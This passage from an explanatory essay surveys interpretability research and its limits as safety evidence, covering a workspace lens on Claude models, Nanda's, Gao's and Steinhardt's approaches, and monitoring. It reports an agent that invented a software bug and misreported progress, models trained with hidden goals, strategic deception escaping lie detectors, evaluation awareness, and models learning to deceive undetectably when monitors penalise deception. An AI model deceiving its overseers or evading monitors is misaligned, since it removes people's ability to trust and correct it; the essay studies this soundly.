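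This isn't true of everything the model does. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Suppressing the most active J-space directions made the model much worse at reasoning in several steps, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer many factual questions. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the J-space "is not involved in most of what a language model does".

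The workspace idea also led to the prediction that, if a model reasons silently with things it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted should change its behaviour even without an interruption. Researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on honesty when asked to pause mid-task. They then tested it, without any pause, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but made no difference to the original model. On a second test of deception, suppressing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

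Hendrycks and Hiscott could cite this work as a success for their top-down approach, since the researchers learned a good deal about how the model reasons without tracing every circuit. But the researchers had to calculate J from the model's internal workings, and their result is a coarse functional decomposition that divides the model's processing into two kinds with different roles. It also doesn't explain how the model gets from spinning webs to "spider" and from "spider" to 8, as a circuit would.

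The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. Swapping number words often failed, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the model does arithmetic elsewhere or because the lens represents numbers badly.

### Three replies to partial understanding

Interpretability researchers now disagree about how to respond to the claim that understanding will stay partial. Nanda largely accepts it for practical purposes. His team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and he says near-complete reverse engineering still feels "far out of reach". His reasons overlap with the critics'. He cites superposition across layers, self-repair, the errors SAEs leave, and the growing importance of long conversations and agents. He adds that he can't rule out success with more time.

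Nanda proposes choosing a goal that matters for safety and then a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress toward that goal. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. His team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, and he now thinks they would have learned faster from such tasks. For example, they had expected detectors built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

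Researchers risk getting better at the task without getting closer to the goal. Nanda himself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that explicitly think "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, raises the same concern, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that efforts to improve the score will replace efforts to understand models altogether. A commenter on Nanda's essay objected that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how their discoveries would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements.

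In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao defends trying to fully understand neural networks as a long-term bet. He compares present methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

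Gao thinks researchers can judge his bet by measuring progress. For example, if someone claims that a feature is active whenever a text mentions Paris, researchers can replace the feature's real activations with those the claim predicts and check how much worse the model performs. They can apply similar tests to circuits and make the tests stricter over time. Gao hopes to reach a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and use what people learn from it to tackle GPT-2.

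GPT-1 dates from 2018, so even success would leave a long way to go. Nanda sees no sign that models built to be interpretable will become cheap enough to replace the most advanced ones. A commenter on Gao's essay likes most of the research but dislikes aiming for something "probably impossible". Gao admits it may be impossible and bases his case on how large the benefit would be.

Steinhardt, who warned in 2023 that complex systems are hard to control, criticizes both positions in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025). He writes that pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how a network's computations build on one another, and that the ambitious approach is indirect and perhaps impossible. He proposes training an AI assistant to understand the network and help people get answers from it.

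In his group's example, the Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder turns the network's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses only this list to predict what the network will write. After training on a large amount of text, the decoder also learns to answer questions from people. People can inspect the list, which is meant to keep the decoder's answers tied to what is happening in the network. More data and computing power should also improve the assistant, whereas human readers don't scale in this way.

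This approach relies on an assistant that could hold an explanation far too long for anyone to read. But the assistant is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands, and it might predict the other network's behaviour well for the wrong reasons. Activations contain a lot of information about the input text, so the assistant could work out the topic and guess a typical reply without learning how the network produces its replies. Steinhardt suggests training assistants to make claims that people can test, such as which neurons to remove to stop a behaviour. Testing would expose many false explanations, but only for the questions that people test.

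### Partial accounts as safety evidence

A partial account of a model supports some claims about its safety much better than others. It is good at showing that something is present. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment gave Anthropic a strong reason to distrust its earlier result of 0%, even though the researchers understood only a little of what the model was doing. The experiment didn't establish that the true rate was 8%, because the steering removed only some of the awareness and may have had side effects.

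Showing that something is absent is much harder. The workspace researchers asked Claude to continue a text with lines of roughly equal length. The model broke its own lines in about the right places, so it must have been tracking their length, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long a line was. Anyone using the lens as a monitor would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't tracking length until it was asked.

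How much such gaps matter depends on whether they are random. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised Nanda's view as that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people to muddle through, if they also use other techniques. Suppose a harmful plan involves three concepts and a monitor misses each of them 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the monitor misses all three in one case in 1,000. If it misses them together, because the plan uses processing that it can't read, it misses all three in one case in ten. Other safeguards help most when they fail in different cases from the monitor.

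If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor detects deception, they may teach it to deceive in ways the monitor can't detect. A commenter on Gao's essay thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can be, and hopes that a deeper account would let developers correct the cause of the deception instead of suppressing the signal. Even without this penalty, further training changes the weights, so developers have to check again whether an old explanation still holds.

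Barez and colleagues warn that guarantees built on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly". A developer can reduce this risk by claiming only what the evidence covers, for example that a monitor caught 95% of known attacks of a certain kind on this version of the model. That claim could justify using the model for a task where an occasional failure does little harm and people would notice it, but not giving the model control of something where a single failure would be a disaster, because an attack from the missed 5%, or one nobody has thought of, could cause that failure.
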